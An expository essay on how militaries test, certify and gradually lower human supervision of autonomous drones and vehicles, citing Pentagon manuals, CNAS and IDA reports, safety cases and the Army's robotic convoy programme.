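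A recognition program can score well because it has learned what trucks look like, or because it has memorised the pictures in the test. To distinguish the two, the Department of Defense manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the software on the first set and adjust its settings with the second. Developers and testers share the third, so that both measure the finished software in the same way. The fourth, the independent set, has no examples in common with the others, and testers keep it from the developers. It must represent operational conditions and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

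Suppose the range drone's developer trained the software on 50,000 photographs, some of which show the range's three scrapped trucks. Flights over those trucks would not be an independent test, even if each flight was new. The testers would need to bring in other trucks.

The ban on shared examples also allows near-duplicates. Two frames from the same video, a tenth of a second apart, count as different examples, but software trained on one has practically been trained on the other. It would be safer to withhold whole locations, days or vehicles from training.

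Withheld data also become less independent with use. Suppose 20 versions of the developer's software are tested on the same 200 withheld pictures, and each version's true success rate is 90%. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 94% by luck. A developer who learns the scores and delivers that version has fitted the software to the test without seeing the pictures. The manual allows for an independent set that grows over time, which helps if the testers also limit how many scores they give out.

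*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers and contractors the same validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulations, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. These recommendations conflict if a contractor can practise on the exact scenarios that the testers will use. A programme could avoid this by sharing the simulator but withholding the test scenarios.

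### Conditions that resemble service

The Department of Defense manual requires operational test agencies to define their own criteria for an adequate test. It gives two examples of measures: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features found in the operational environment also appear in the data. The second measure could reveal that the range drone's data include snow and dusk but never snow at dusk. The manual does not specify an adequate score for either measure.

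Designed experiments help testers choose the combinations. The team plans a set of runs in advance so that it can separate the effects of several factors, including effects that appear only when two factors occur together. In this invented example, the range drone makes 20 flights in each of four combinations, and the table shows how often it chooses the right truck:

| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
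| Dry grass | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Snow | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

A team that started with dry grass in daylight and changed one factor at a time would have tested dusk and snow separately, concluded that neither mattered much, and missed that the drone fails when the two are combined. The order of the flights also matters. If the team made all the dusk flights in the last week, when dust had built up on the lens, it could not tell whether the low light or the dust had caused the failures.

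The overall result is 67 correct choices in 80 flights, or about 84%, but that figure depends on the mix of conditions in the test plan. If only 2% of the army's missions took place over snow at dusk and 70% over dry grass in daylight, the same results would imply a success rate of around 97%. In a winter campaign with half of all missions over snow at dusk, the rate would be about 71%.

Some combinations are too dangerous or expensive to fly. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends mixing live tests with two kinds of simulation: "virtual" simulation, in which real people operate simulated systems, and "constructive" simulation, in which simulated people do. One real drone could fly over the range while its software also received data about three simulated drones and a moving column of simulated trucks. The operator would supervise all four drones on one screen, with no danger of a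 real collision between them.

The guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in the simulation where practical, but some autonomy software is designed to run only in real time. Running the simulation faster may then make it less realistic, which removes much of the advantage of simulating. The guidebook also recommends checking that the simulator reproduces the spread of live results as well as their average. If simulated and live payloads both land three metres from the truck on average, but a few live ones land 20 metres away and no simulated ones do, the simulator fails to reproduce the drops most likely to hurt someone.

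In adversarial testing, the testers play the enemy. The Department of Defense manual requires live fire tests to include data poisoning (tampering with the data that the software learns from or is tested on) and evasion (deceiving the finished software). The guidebook recommends repeating the attacks as testers learn more about the system, and cautions that their assumptions about an adversary may be wrong. Testers should therefore be free to invent tricks, because a fixed list of attacks will mostly test the defences that the developer prepared for it.

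The guidebook's methods also include failure-path testing. For the range drone, testers could disconnect the satellite receiver in flight and check whether the software detects the loss, the geofence switches to its separate position source, the operator gets a warning and the drone reaches a safe state. Even if each step works in a laboratory, the sequence could fail outdoors, for example because the warning arrives after the drone has crossed the boundary.

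### The operator as part of the system

The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system goes beyond its expected limits. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. Of the manual's requirements, this one comes closest to a test of supervision. But the manual does not specify how many operators should take part or how many faults they should face, so a programme could comply by testing a few rested operators who know what to expect.

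Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) presented the proposals in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* at a Seoul session of REAIM, an international conference on responsible military AI. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that the "system" under test should include the people whose actions affect its performance. He said many systems are designed on the assumption that a human will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check that assumption effectively. They also often overlook the possibility that a human will cancel a correct decision.

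The session paper illustrates the problem with two systems, one with 95% reliable software and one with 90%. The second may perform better if its operator is better at correcting mistakes. Suppose the first operator catches one error in five and the second catches four in five. The first system then makes a harmful mistake in 4% of cases and the second in 2%. But if the second operator also cancels 3% of the software's correct decisions, that system goes wrong in nearly 5% of cases, though a cancelled attack usually does less harm than an attack on the wrong target. A test of the software alone would not measure how many errors the operators catch or how many correct decisions they cancel.

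Testing people is slow, and the paper estimates that most systems will be tested with tens of participants at best. If 30 operators each faced one inserted fault and all of them stopped it, the rate at which operators miss such faults could still be as high as 9.5% under the zero-failure bound. Giving each operator ten faults would produce 300 results, but they would not be independent, and operators would expect the later faults. A test of this size can reveal a bad display or an unmanageable workload, but it cannot show that operators will almost never miss a fault.

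Simulating the operators would avoid the shortage of participants. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulation tools for assessing workload and human performance, whereas Helmer considers effective modelling highly desirable but not yet achievable in a validated way. His caution seems right for rare surprises, which matter most in supervision. A workload model could still help to reject an overcrowded console before anyone builds it.

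Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, told the same session that evaluation should cover users' training and their understanding of the system, and that testers should repeat it when the context of use changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of war. The audience disagreed about what "human-centred" testing means. More than half agreed that it includes testing with human operators in the intended conditions, but more people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so the responses don't establish what professional testers think. They suggest, however, that a rule requiring "human-centred" tests would have to define the term.

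In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system to evaluate AI models. The system should compare the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together, including when networks are failing (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). This comparison would show whether adding a human improves the result or only reassures people. The request also called for clear results that establish what counts as a good score, but it did not specify that score.

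### From test results to a claim

Software can make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, a driving system may stop because it detects a shade of red rather than a stop sign. The Department of Defense guidebook's methods include cognitive instrumentation, which records what happens inside the software as it makes decisions. For a drone on a test range, the log could contain every object the software evaluated, how it ranked them and its next planned action. However, a confidence score of 0.93 does not explain why a neural network ranked one truck above other objects, and recording may slow the software enough to change its timing.

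The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim should be narrow enough for evidence to contradict it. A narrow claim also suits task-based certification, which approves a system for one task at a time. The example below uses the 200 range flights with six takeovers and counts a drop on anything other than an intended truck as an accident.

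The claim is that version 7 of the range drone's software will cause an accident on no more than 4% of flights over dry grass in daylight, with an inert payload and only the drone's ordinary operator supervising.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The army will field the version that flew | A software fingerprint, recorded before each flight | Someone changed the recognition software after flight 180 |
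| The developer had not seen the targets | The test agency chose the trucks and searched the training data for them | The training data include video of the same trucks |
| The flights sampled the stated conditions | Times and truck positions picked at random within the limits | The crew cancelled flights when the light was poor |
| The result does not depend on supervision that existed only during the tests | A log and replay of all six takeovers, at most three of which prevented an accident | The safety operator gave the ordinary operator advice that nobody logged |
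| The ordinary operator can call the drone off in time | Thirty operators who each stopped an unannounced fault at the end of a full shift | The operators had guessed when the faults would come |
| The drone will stay inside the range | Analysis of the geofence, and flights in strong wind | The geofence and the drone rely on the same receiver |

With three prevented accidents, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3.8%, so the data support the claim if the flights were independent of one another. If further analysis showed that a fourth takeover had prevented an accident, the bound would rise to about 4.5% and the data would no longer support the claim. The team could then run more test flights, fix the fault and start a new record, or make a weaker claim.

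The sub-claim about supervision is the easiest to overlook because its evidence concerns people the army will not deploy. A remark from the safety operator to the ordinary operator, such as "Watch the one on the left," could prevent an accident as effectively as a takeover, but it would not appear in a log of takeovers. The team should therefore record the crew's conversations or place the safety operator out of the ordinary operator's hearing.

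Britain has used arguments of this kind for decades. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to argue, in an assurance case called a safety case, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard covers defence systems in general and sets no single acceptable failure rate for autonomous weapons.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An army could make the same mistake after 200 accident-free flights. It would help to write down the doubts before collecting the evidence and to pay someone outside the programme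 to argue for them.

### Agreement, conflict and missing numbers

| Standard | Status | Main contribution | General numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding for operational and live fire tests | Withheld data; tests of how users react | None |
| Guidebook for developmental testers | Advice | Methods for designing and recording tests | None |
| CNAS | Think-tank recommendations | Information-sharing in contracts; shared tools; testable measures | None |
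| Helmer and colleagues | Conference proposals | Treating the human as part of the system | None; 95% and 90% are illustrations |
| Defence Standard 00-056 | British standard for defence contracts | A safety case for a stated use and environment | None |

The American documents and the REAIM proposals both recommend that testing start early, involve operators and continue after fielding. They differ more on how tightly to control the process. CNAS recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the main performance measures together, because a technical score may not correspond to mission success. This is sensible during development, but a programme that revises its measures after the final test could choose ones it passes. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army told the REAIM session that prescriptive, input-based assurance may not suit AI, and called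 for a focus on outcomes. However, judging a trial by outcomes such as the absence of accidents can overlook six human takeovers.

The most direct conflict over supervision is about safety during tests. CNAS recommends broadening test-safety policies to reflect that uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. It expects this change to make testing more efficient. On an empty range, it could justify removing a safety operator, which would make the trial more like operational use. But MIL-STD-882E rates severity by the worst plausible harm, whether or not the vehicle has a crew. This older rule is better when people are nearby, as the capsized support boat off California shows.

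The lack of a general threshold is defensible, because a failure rate that is acceptable for a supply truck could be far too high for a weapon. Each programme therefore has to set its own figure, preferably before the first flight. Someone also has to turn broad principles into things testers can measure. CNAS gives this job to the offices responsible for the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, but KJZZ reports that the division managing education on that policy had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the policy's principles.

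### Objections and replies

Independent tests cost money because they need staff, ranges and simulators. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed a reorganisation that cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, partly to save money. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year and included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one fast purchasing route. This directly affects the manual, because the Director has to approve exceptions to it for programmes on that list.

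Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that eliminating the office's funding would cost more than it saved. That is plausible, since design changes become more expensive later in a programme, but nobody has shown it for autonomous weapons. GAO identified only a risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", and some programmes left the list because their tests were complete. A stronger reply is that some useful measures, such as withholding data, recording the software version and logging takeovers, cost little because they require few extra flights.

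In his January memo, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of the CNAS report that a rush to beat China would mean discovering on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* adds that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it.

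The commentary supports removing many of the old barriers, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss. It also reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects despite the new power to waive requirements, so testing rules were probably not the only cause of delay. Testers can also save time by building the withheld data set and the simulator while the developer is still writing the software.

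On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's test office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Military Times reports that the law requires the test office to publish these reports online.

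The Pentagon's concern about disclosure is reasonable for some facts, such as which camouflage net defeats a drone, because an enemy could use them. But restricting reports that were public for years does little to hide them from a government that has already copied them, and it makes new claims harder for the public to check. A trial report could omit which net worked and still disclose that eight drones had eight safety pilots. An adversary could infer from a high number of takeovers that the software was immature, so in some cases the figure might go only to Congress and to independent reviewers with security clearance.

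**Developers' control of data.** A company may regard its training data and trained models as trade secrets, but without them testers may struggle to run the software in their own simulator. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations therefore work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the data, the models and the developer's computing environment. CNAS recommends that contracts also require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new concerns, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI".

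Companies could respond that such terms will raise prices or drive away bidders, and that testers can judge a system by its behaviour alone. Behaviour is enough for many tests, but testers cannot tell from it whether the test pictures were already in the training data. They need at least a way to search those data, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Hegseth's memo could help, because it requires AI systems to have documented interfaces that other companies can use without the main contractor's support. Testers could connect their recording equipment through the same interfaces. The government should negotiate these terms before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

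### What a trial report should disclose about supervision

The following list draws on the standards above and on the trials and accidents described earlier. None of the standards prescribes the whole list.

- **Claim:** what the trial is meant to show, and the level of supervision for which the claim holds.
- **People:** everyone who could stop the system, where they were, what they could see and which control or order they could use.
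- **Automatic controls:** every geofence, cut-off and runtime assurance monitor, with its limits.
- **Difference from service:** which of these people and controls will remain when the system is fielded.
- **Workload:** how many systems each person supervised, for how long, with what training, and whether they expected faults.
- **Approvals:** what a human approved, how long before the weapon's release or impact, and until when the human could withdraw the approval.
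- **Gaps:** any period when nobody could intervene, including losses of the data link.
- **Runs:** the total number, the software version used in each, and the reason for leaving any run out of the results.
- **Takeovers:** who or what intervened, what triggered it, what the software was about to do, and the probable result without it.
- **Informal help:** any advice or warning that influenced the operator without counting as a takeover.
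- **Operator errors:** problems the operator missed, and correct decisions the operator cancelled.
- **Independence:** who designed, ran and judged the trial, and whether an independent observer received the complete logs.

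## Lowering supervision by stages

A thorough trial report may contain much stronger evidence for some of a drone's abilities than for others. An army can respond with staged release, approving one task or condition at a time and lowering supervision as evidence accumulates. Unlike the build-up approach within a test campaign, staged release lets soldiers use the drone for real work between steps.

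### Treating a machine like a junior doctor

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, proposed a detailed version of this approach in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), called "Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding". It is meant for systems that do several tasks requiring different skills, could seriously harm people, are too hard to simulate convincingly, and have not yet earned trust in the real world. The paper's example is a robot neurosurgeon. Brains vary between patients and millimetres matter in surgery, so a simulator could hardly replace live operations, but an unproven robot could kill the patient.

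Hospitals have the same problem with residents, junior doctors training in a specialty. A resident starts with low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. The supervisor may also ask what the resident would do in a riskier procedure for the patient in front of them. Residents who do well get less supervision on the easier tasks and start doing harder ones under supervision.

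For a military system, testers would first certify the least risky capability that is still useful, and the armed forces would field the system for that alone. Porter and colleagues describe an autonomous fighter approved only for reconnaissance. During those missions, its software also records which electronic attacks it would have made, without carrying them out. If evaluators find these "shadow" decisions good enough, the aircraft may start making electronic attacks on equipment, with a human approving each one. The process then repeats for the next capability.

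The aircraft must therefore already have the riskier capability, in nearly final form, before anyone has approved its use. In ordinary incremental fielding, developers usually have not finished it by then. The software also does not have to learn on the job as a medical resident does, so it can stay unchanged and all the evidence can concern one version.

### What shadow decisions can and cannot show

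The system has to record its own decisions and the conditions in which it made them, and Porter and colleagues see no other feasible way to collect this evidence. For the range drone, the army would have to keep the video as well as a list of the objects the software called trucks, and pay people to check a sample of the video, because the list would leave out any trucks the software missed. The results would be harder to check over enemy territory, where an analyst may never find out what was under a tarpaulin, than in an exercise, where the umpires know where every truck is.

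The recordings also need protection. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy might partly reverse-engineer the system by reading such data, or corrupt the evaluation by altering it.

A shadow decision also changes nothing on the ground. After a real attack, drivers scatter and soldiers start shooting at drones, which makes the next decision harder. Shadow decisions also don't test the release mechanism or give practice to the operator who will later approve attacks. They are good evidence about which truck the software would choose first, but weaker evidence about the rest of an attack.

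### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers recommends a similar idea, task-based certification. Testers check whether the system can do a whole task that its mission depends on, in realistic conditions, instead of checking each requirement separately. They divide the task into smaller ones and set measures for each, such as accuracy, time and safety. For the range drone, they might divide "find trucks" into covering the area, noticing vehicles, telling trucks from other vehicles and reporting their positions. Testers can withhold approval for one task and let the system start work on the others.

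The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time to build and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective. The method also assumes that the system will improve and take on more tasks, which some systems never need to do.

More questionably, the guidebook recommends that certification standards change as autonomy and test methods advance. Better test methods are welcome, but a programme could use this flexibility to lower the pass mark after a drone fails to reach it. The army should settle any change to the standard before anyone sees the test results.

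### How a growth curve can mislead

To judge when a system will be ready for its next task, the guidebook suggests performance growth curves. Testers count events such as major failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions, plot them over time, and fit a curve that predicts future performance. One common curve, which the guidebook does not prescribe, assumes that the total number of failures N after n flights is:

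N = a × nᵇ

The constants a and b come from the data. If b is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. The current failure rate is b × N/n.

Suppose successive versions of the range drone's software chose the wrong object 16 times in the first 100 flights and 32 times in the first 400. Four times as many flights produced twice as many mistakes, so b is 0.5 and the current rate is 0.5 × 32/400, or 4%. If the curve holds, the rate will fall to 1% at flight 6,400.

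That prediction is sensitive to small changes in the data. If two of the 16 early mistakes had happened just after flight 100 instead of before it, the total would still be 32, but the prediction would move to about flight 19,000. The guidebook warns about imprecise estimates like this one, unsuitable models and unchecked assumptions.

It also notes that most models ignore changes in the environment. If the flights began over snow and ended over dry grass, the curve would show improvement even if the software had stayed the same. Combining different kinds of failure in one curve can also mislead. If 30 of the 32 mistakes involved haystacks and the last two involved civilian vans, the curve would show improvement while the drone became more dangerous. A separate curve for serious mistakes would be the right response, but two events are too few to fit one.

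A growth curve also combines results from many versions of the system. It can help a programme decide when to attempt the next stage, but the evidence for entering that stage should come from the version that will fly in that stage.

### Four stages for the range drone

The thresholds below are judgements about an invented system, and a real programme would need to justify its own. In this plan, a "wrong target" is anything other than a military truck that the army intends to attack.

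| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Supervision in use | What sends the drone back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: flies and films a set route over ground its own army controls | 300 range flights inside the boundary; geofence tested in strong wind and without a satellite signal | An operator watches the map and can bring the drone down | It leaves its route without warning: back to the test range |
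| Detection: searches an area and reports trucks, with no release mechanism fitted | Recordings from navigation flights, in which the software found at least 90% of the trucks | An operator checks each report before anyone acts on it | It finds fewer than 90% of the trucks in a monthly check: back to navigation |
| Strike with approval: proposes a truck and waits | 300 flights with checked shadow attacks, none on a wrong target; live drops on the range; operators who refused planted wrong targets | An operator approves or refuses each drop | An operator approves a wrong target, or the software proposes three in 50 flights: back to detection |
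| Strike with a standby supervisor: attacks unless someone stops it | 2,995 flights with checked proposals, none on a wrong target; supervisors who stopped planted mistakes in time | One supervisor per drone can call off each drop | It attacks a wrong target, or a call-off arrives too late: back to approval |

If the flights are independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrong choices is 1% after the 300 shadow attacks and 0.1% after the 2,995 proposals. For the standby stage, a wrong proposal counts against the software even if the operator refused it, because the army is about to stop requiring the operator's approval.

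This standard is demanding, because a drone that chose a wrong target on average once in 10,000 flights would still fail it about a quarter of the time. But fielding makes the evidence much easier to collect. Fifty drones that each fly twice a day would complete 2,995 flights in about a month, and flights without a payload can count if the software makes a proposal. Flights in the same month's weather would not be independent, however, so the army should spread them over several seasons and places.

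The standby supervisor also needs time to react. If the software announces its choice 500 metres from the truck, the supervisor has about 14 seconds before the release, roughly twice what an alert operator needs. The standby stage should require the announcement at this distance on every attack, including when the drone switches from one truck to another.

Staged release removes one weakness of ordinary trials. At each stage, soldiers supervise the system as the army intends for that stage, without a safety operator beside them. The record of the approval stage is therefore direct evidence about strikes with approval. It becomes indirect evidence only when the army uses it to justify strikes without approval.

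### What the stages take for granted

The plan works only if the army can separate the drone's skills. Porter and colleagues explain that this may be difficult because a new component can connect to only one other part and still affect everything downstream. The range drone's recognition software might slow the shared computer enough to delay a turn at the boundary, even though both programs had passed their own tests. The plan's best safeguard is that the drone carries all its software from the first stage, with the recognition program running in the background, so most of these interactions appear while the drone is unarmed. But the unarmed stages cannot reveal all of them. The drone becomes two kilograms lighter when it drops its payload, and only a real drop will show how it handles afterwards.

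Performance on early tasks also has to help predict performance on later ones. A thousand perfect flights along a set route are almost no evidence of whether the drone can distinguish a truck from an ambulance. Supporters can reasonably answer that the shadow decisions provide this evidence, as long as the conditions match. But an enemy has less reason to build decoys for a drone that only films. Once the drones start attacking, decoys will appear, and the earlier record will overstate how well the software performs. The army can reduce this gap with exercises against people paid to fool the drone, and it could also begin each strike stage with a few drones in one area.

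Long, uneventful watches make it hard for supervisors to stay attentive, and so does the machine's success. Sparrow and colleagues report that a machine's sustained good performance repeatedly increases people's trust in it. An operator who has approved 500 correct proposals is likely to approve the next one quickly. Planting wrong targets among the proposals would show how many mistakes operators still catch. Porter and colleagues accept a human as a temporary safety layer only for tasks that people can meaningfully oversee. It would therefore be wise to make the software's own record good enough for the standby stage before counting on the supervisor. The approval stage has no such margin, because the 1% bound depends on a person catching most of the remaining mistakes.

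The last assumption is that commanders will respect the limits in war. This scheme makes that harder than incremental fielding does, because it gives a unit a drone that can already attack but is not allowed to. A commander who is losing soldiers because enemy trucks keep delivering ammunition will want to use the drone against them, and may be right to. Commanders would probably not obey a written limit for long in those circumstances.

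A physical limit would work better. In the navigation and detection stages, the army can leave out the release mechanism. In the approval stage, a software lock can block any drop that has not been approved, and someone outside the unit can hold the key. The Department of Defense directive already calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in weapons, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Senior officers may still need to lift a limit in an emergency. If they do, the exception should have an end date, and evaluators should keep its results separate so that the exception does not become the new standard.

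### Monitoring after fielding

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, future autonomous systems will probably need testing even after they are approved and fielded, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. The guidebook recommends collecting logs, telemetry (data the system transmits while it operates) and user comments, and having "red teams" try to make the fielded system fail. It also notes that this work requires staff and data security, and disrupts operations.

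The monitoring rule for the approval stage sends the range drone back after three wrong proposals in 50 flights. If the true rate of wrong proposals is 1%, a block of 50 flights will trigger the rule by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If the enemy introduces a camouflage net that raises the rate to 10%, the change will trigger the rule within the first block about 89% of the time. This rule would be far too slow for the standby stage, where each wrong choice could be an attack, so a single wrong choice sends the drone back from that stage.

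### Which changes reopen a certificate

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that it has not broken something that used to work. Sparrow and colleagues say this testing "never ends" for autonomous systems, although spot checks may sometimes be enough. They note that the 2012 directive required regression testing only for weapons. An army that treated the range drone as unarmed during the first two stages might therefore skip these tests, even though it planned to use the flights as evidence for a weapon.

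How much to repeat depends on which tasks the change could affect:

| Change | Certificates to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recognition software | Detection and both strike stages | The shadow decisions came from the old version |
| New position receiver or geofence | All four | Every task depends on the drone's position |
| New approval screen | Strike with approval | Operators may notice less, or respond more slowly |
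| Town instead of open country | All four, for towns only | Buildings can block satellite signals, and civilian vehicles are common |
| Enemy starts to cover truck cabs | Detection and both strike stages | The recordings show uncovered trucks |
| One supervisor for four drones | Strike with a standby supervisor | Each drone gets less attention |

The software is the same in the last three rows, so a rule that reopened certificates only after a software update would miss those cases. Each certificate should list the places, seasons, targets and supervision it covers, and should lapse in any other conditions.

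Frequent updates could keep the drone in permanent retesting. Porter and colleagues recommend combining what a fleet learns into batches, so that individual machines do not develop their own weaknesses. Batching also reduces the number of recertifications. However, if a batch contains ten changes and performance gets worse, the team has to work out which change was responsible.

Lowering supervision should be harder than raising it. Any supervisor or commander should be able to send a drone back a stage immediately, without proving that something is wrong. Before a drone moves forward a stage, an independent test organisation should judge the evidence, and a senior official outside the programme should accept the risk. The same test organisation should decide whether a change is big enough to reopen a certificate, because a programme manager with a deadline has a reason to call it minor.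 The US directive's senior reviews would miss many changes that matter for a single task, because only substantial changes trigger a new review.

The Army Evaluation Center could do the judging for the US Army. It already leads the safety process that helps senior leaders decide whether soldiers should receive a piece of equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. The article reports that the Army is making this process much faster. That would help with a system that needs a new release after every batch of updates, provided the evaluators still have time to study the shadow decisions.

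### The Army's convoy trucks

No programme appears to have publicly adopted the scheme by name, and there is no public record of a weapon going through all its stages. The closest documented case is an unarmed one, the US Army's Expedient Leader Follower programme, in which soldiers drove a lead truck and a line of robotic trucks followed its route.

RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) describes three types of convoy that could serve as stages in such a programme. In the "bridging" concept, a soldier sits in the driver's seat of every follower truck. In a partly unmanned convoy, only the lead truck carries soldiers, and in a fully autonomous convoy, none of the trucks do.

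In September 2020 the Army began a year-long demonstration with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and equipped all of the company's trucks. Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021), in *The Future is now at JRTC*, report that the company trained with four followers per leader while a team on site collected data. The Army planned to increase this to nine in the 2030s. Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) says nine was already usual, but four is probably right because Johnson commanded the company.

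Several features resembled staged release. The trucks had a limited task and no weapons, and a human driver could steer one around an obstacle. The trucks could not stop at stop signs or turn left by themselves, which ruled out ordinary roads through towns. The company held a three-to-five-day exercise each month and reported problems. When soldiers asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras, engineers added them within 90 days. Engineers tested new software themselves before soldiers used it, as the U.S. Army's *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* describes. The Army's test command was then due to test Version 2.0 for safety, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*.

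Few results have been published. Military Times reports at least 2,000 "unmanned miles" and that soldiers had "ridden along", but doesn't specify which trucks they were in. None of these accounts gives the number of takeovers or the evidence the Army would have required before moving from four followers to nine. Even without a failure, 2,000 miles would be too few to rule out a rate of about one failure every 670 miles.

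The Army had planned to equip six companies in the 2023 fiscal year. Instead, it began closing the programme that year and paid to convert the trucks back to ordinary ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). The reason given was that the Army would replace its own development with a competition for commercial kits, and Breaking Defense does not report a safety failure. The programme ended before the Army could find out whether success with four followers predicted performance with nine, and a different company's software would need its own record.
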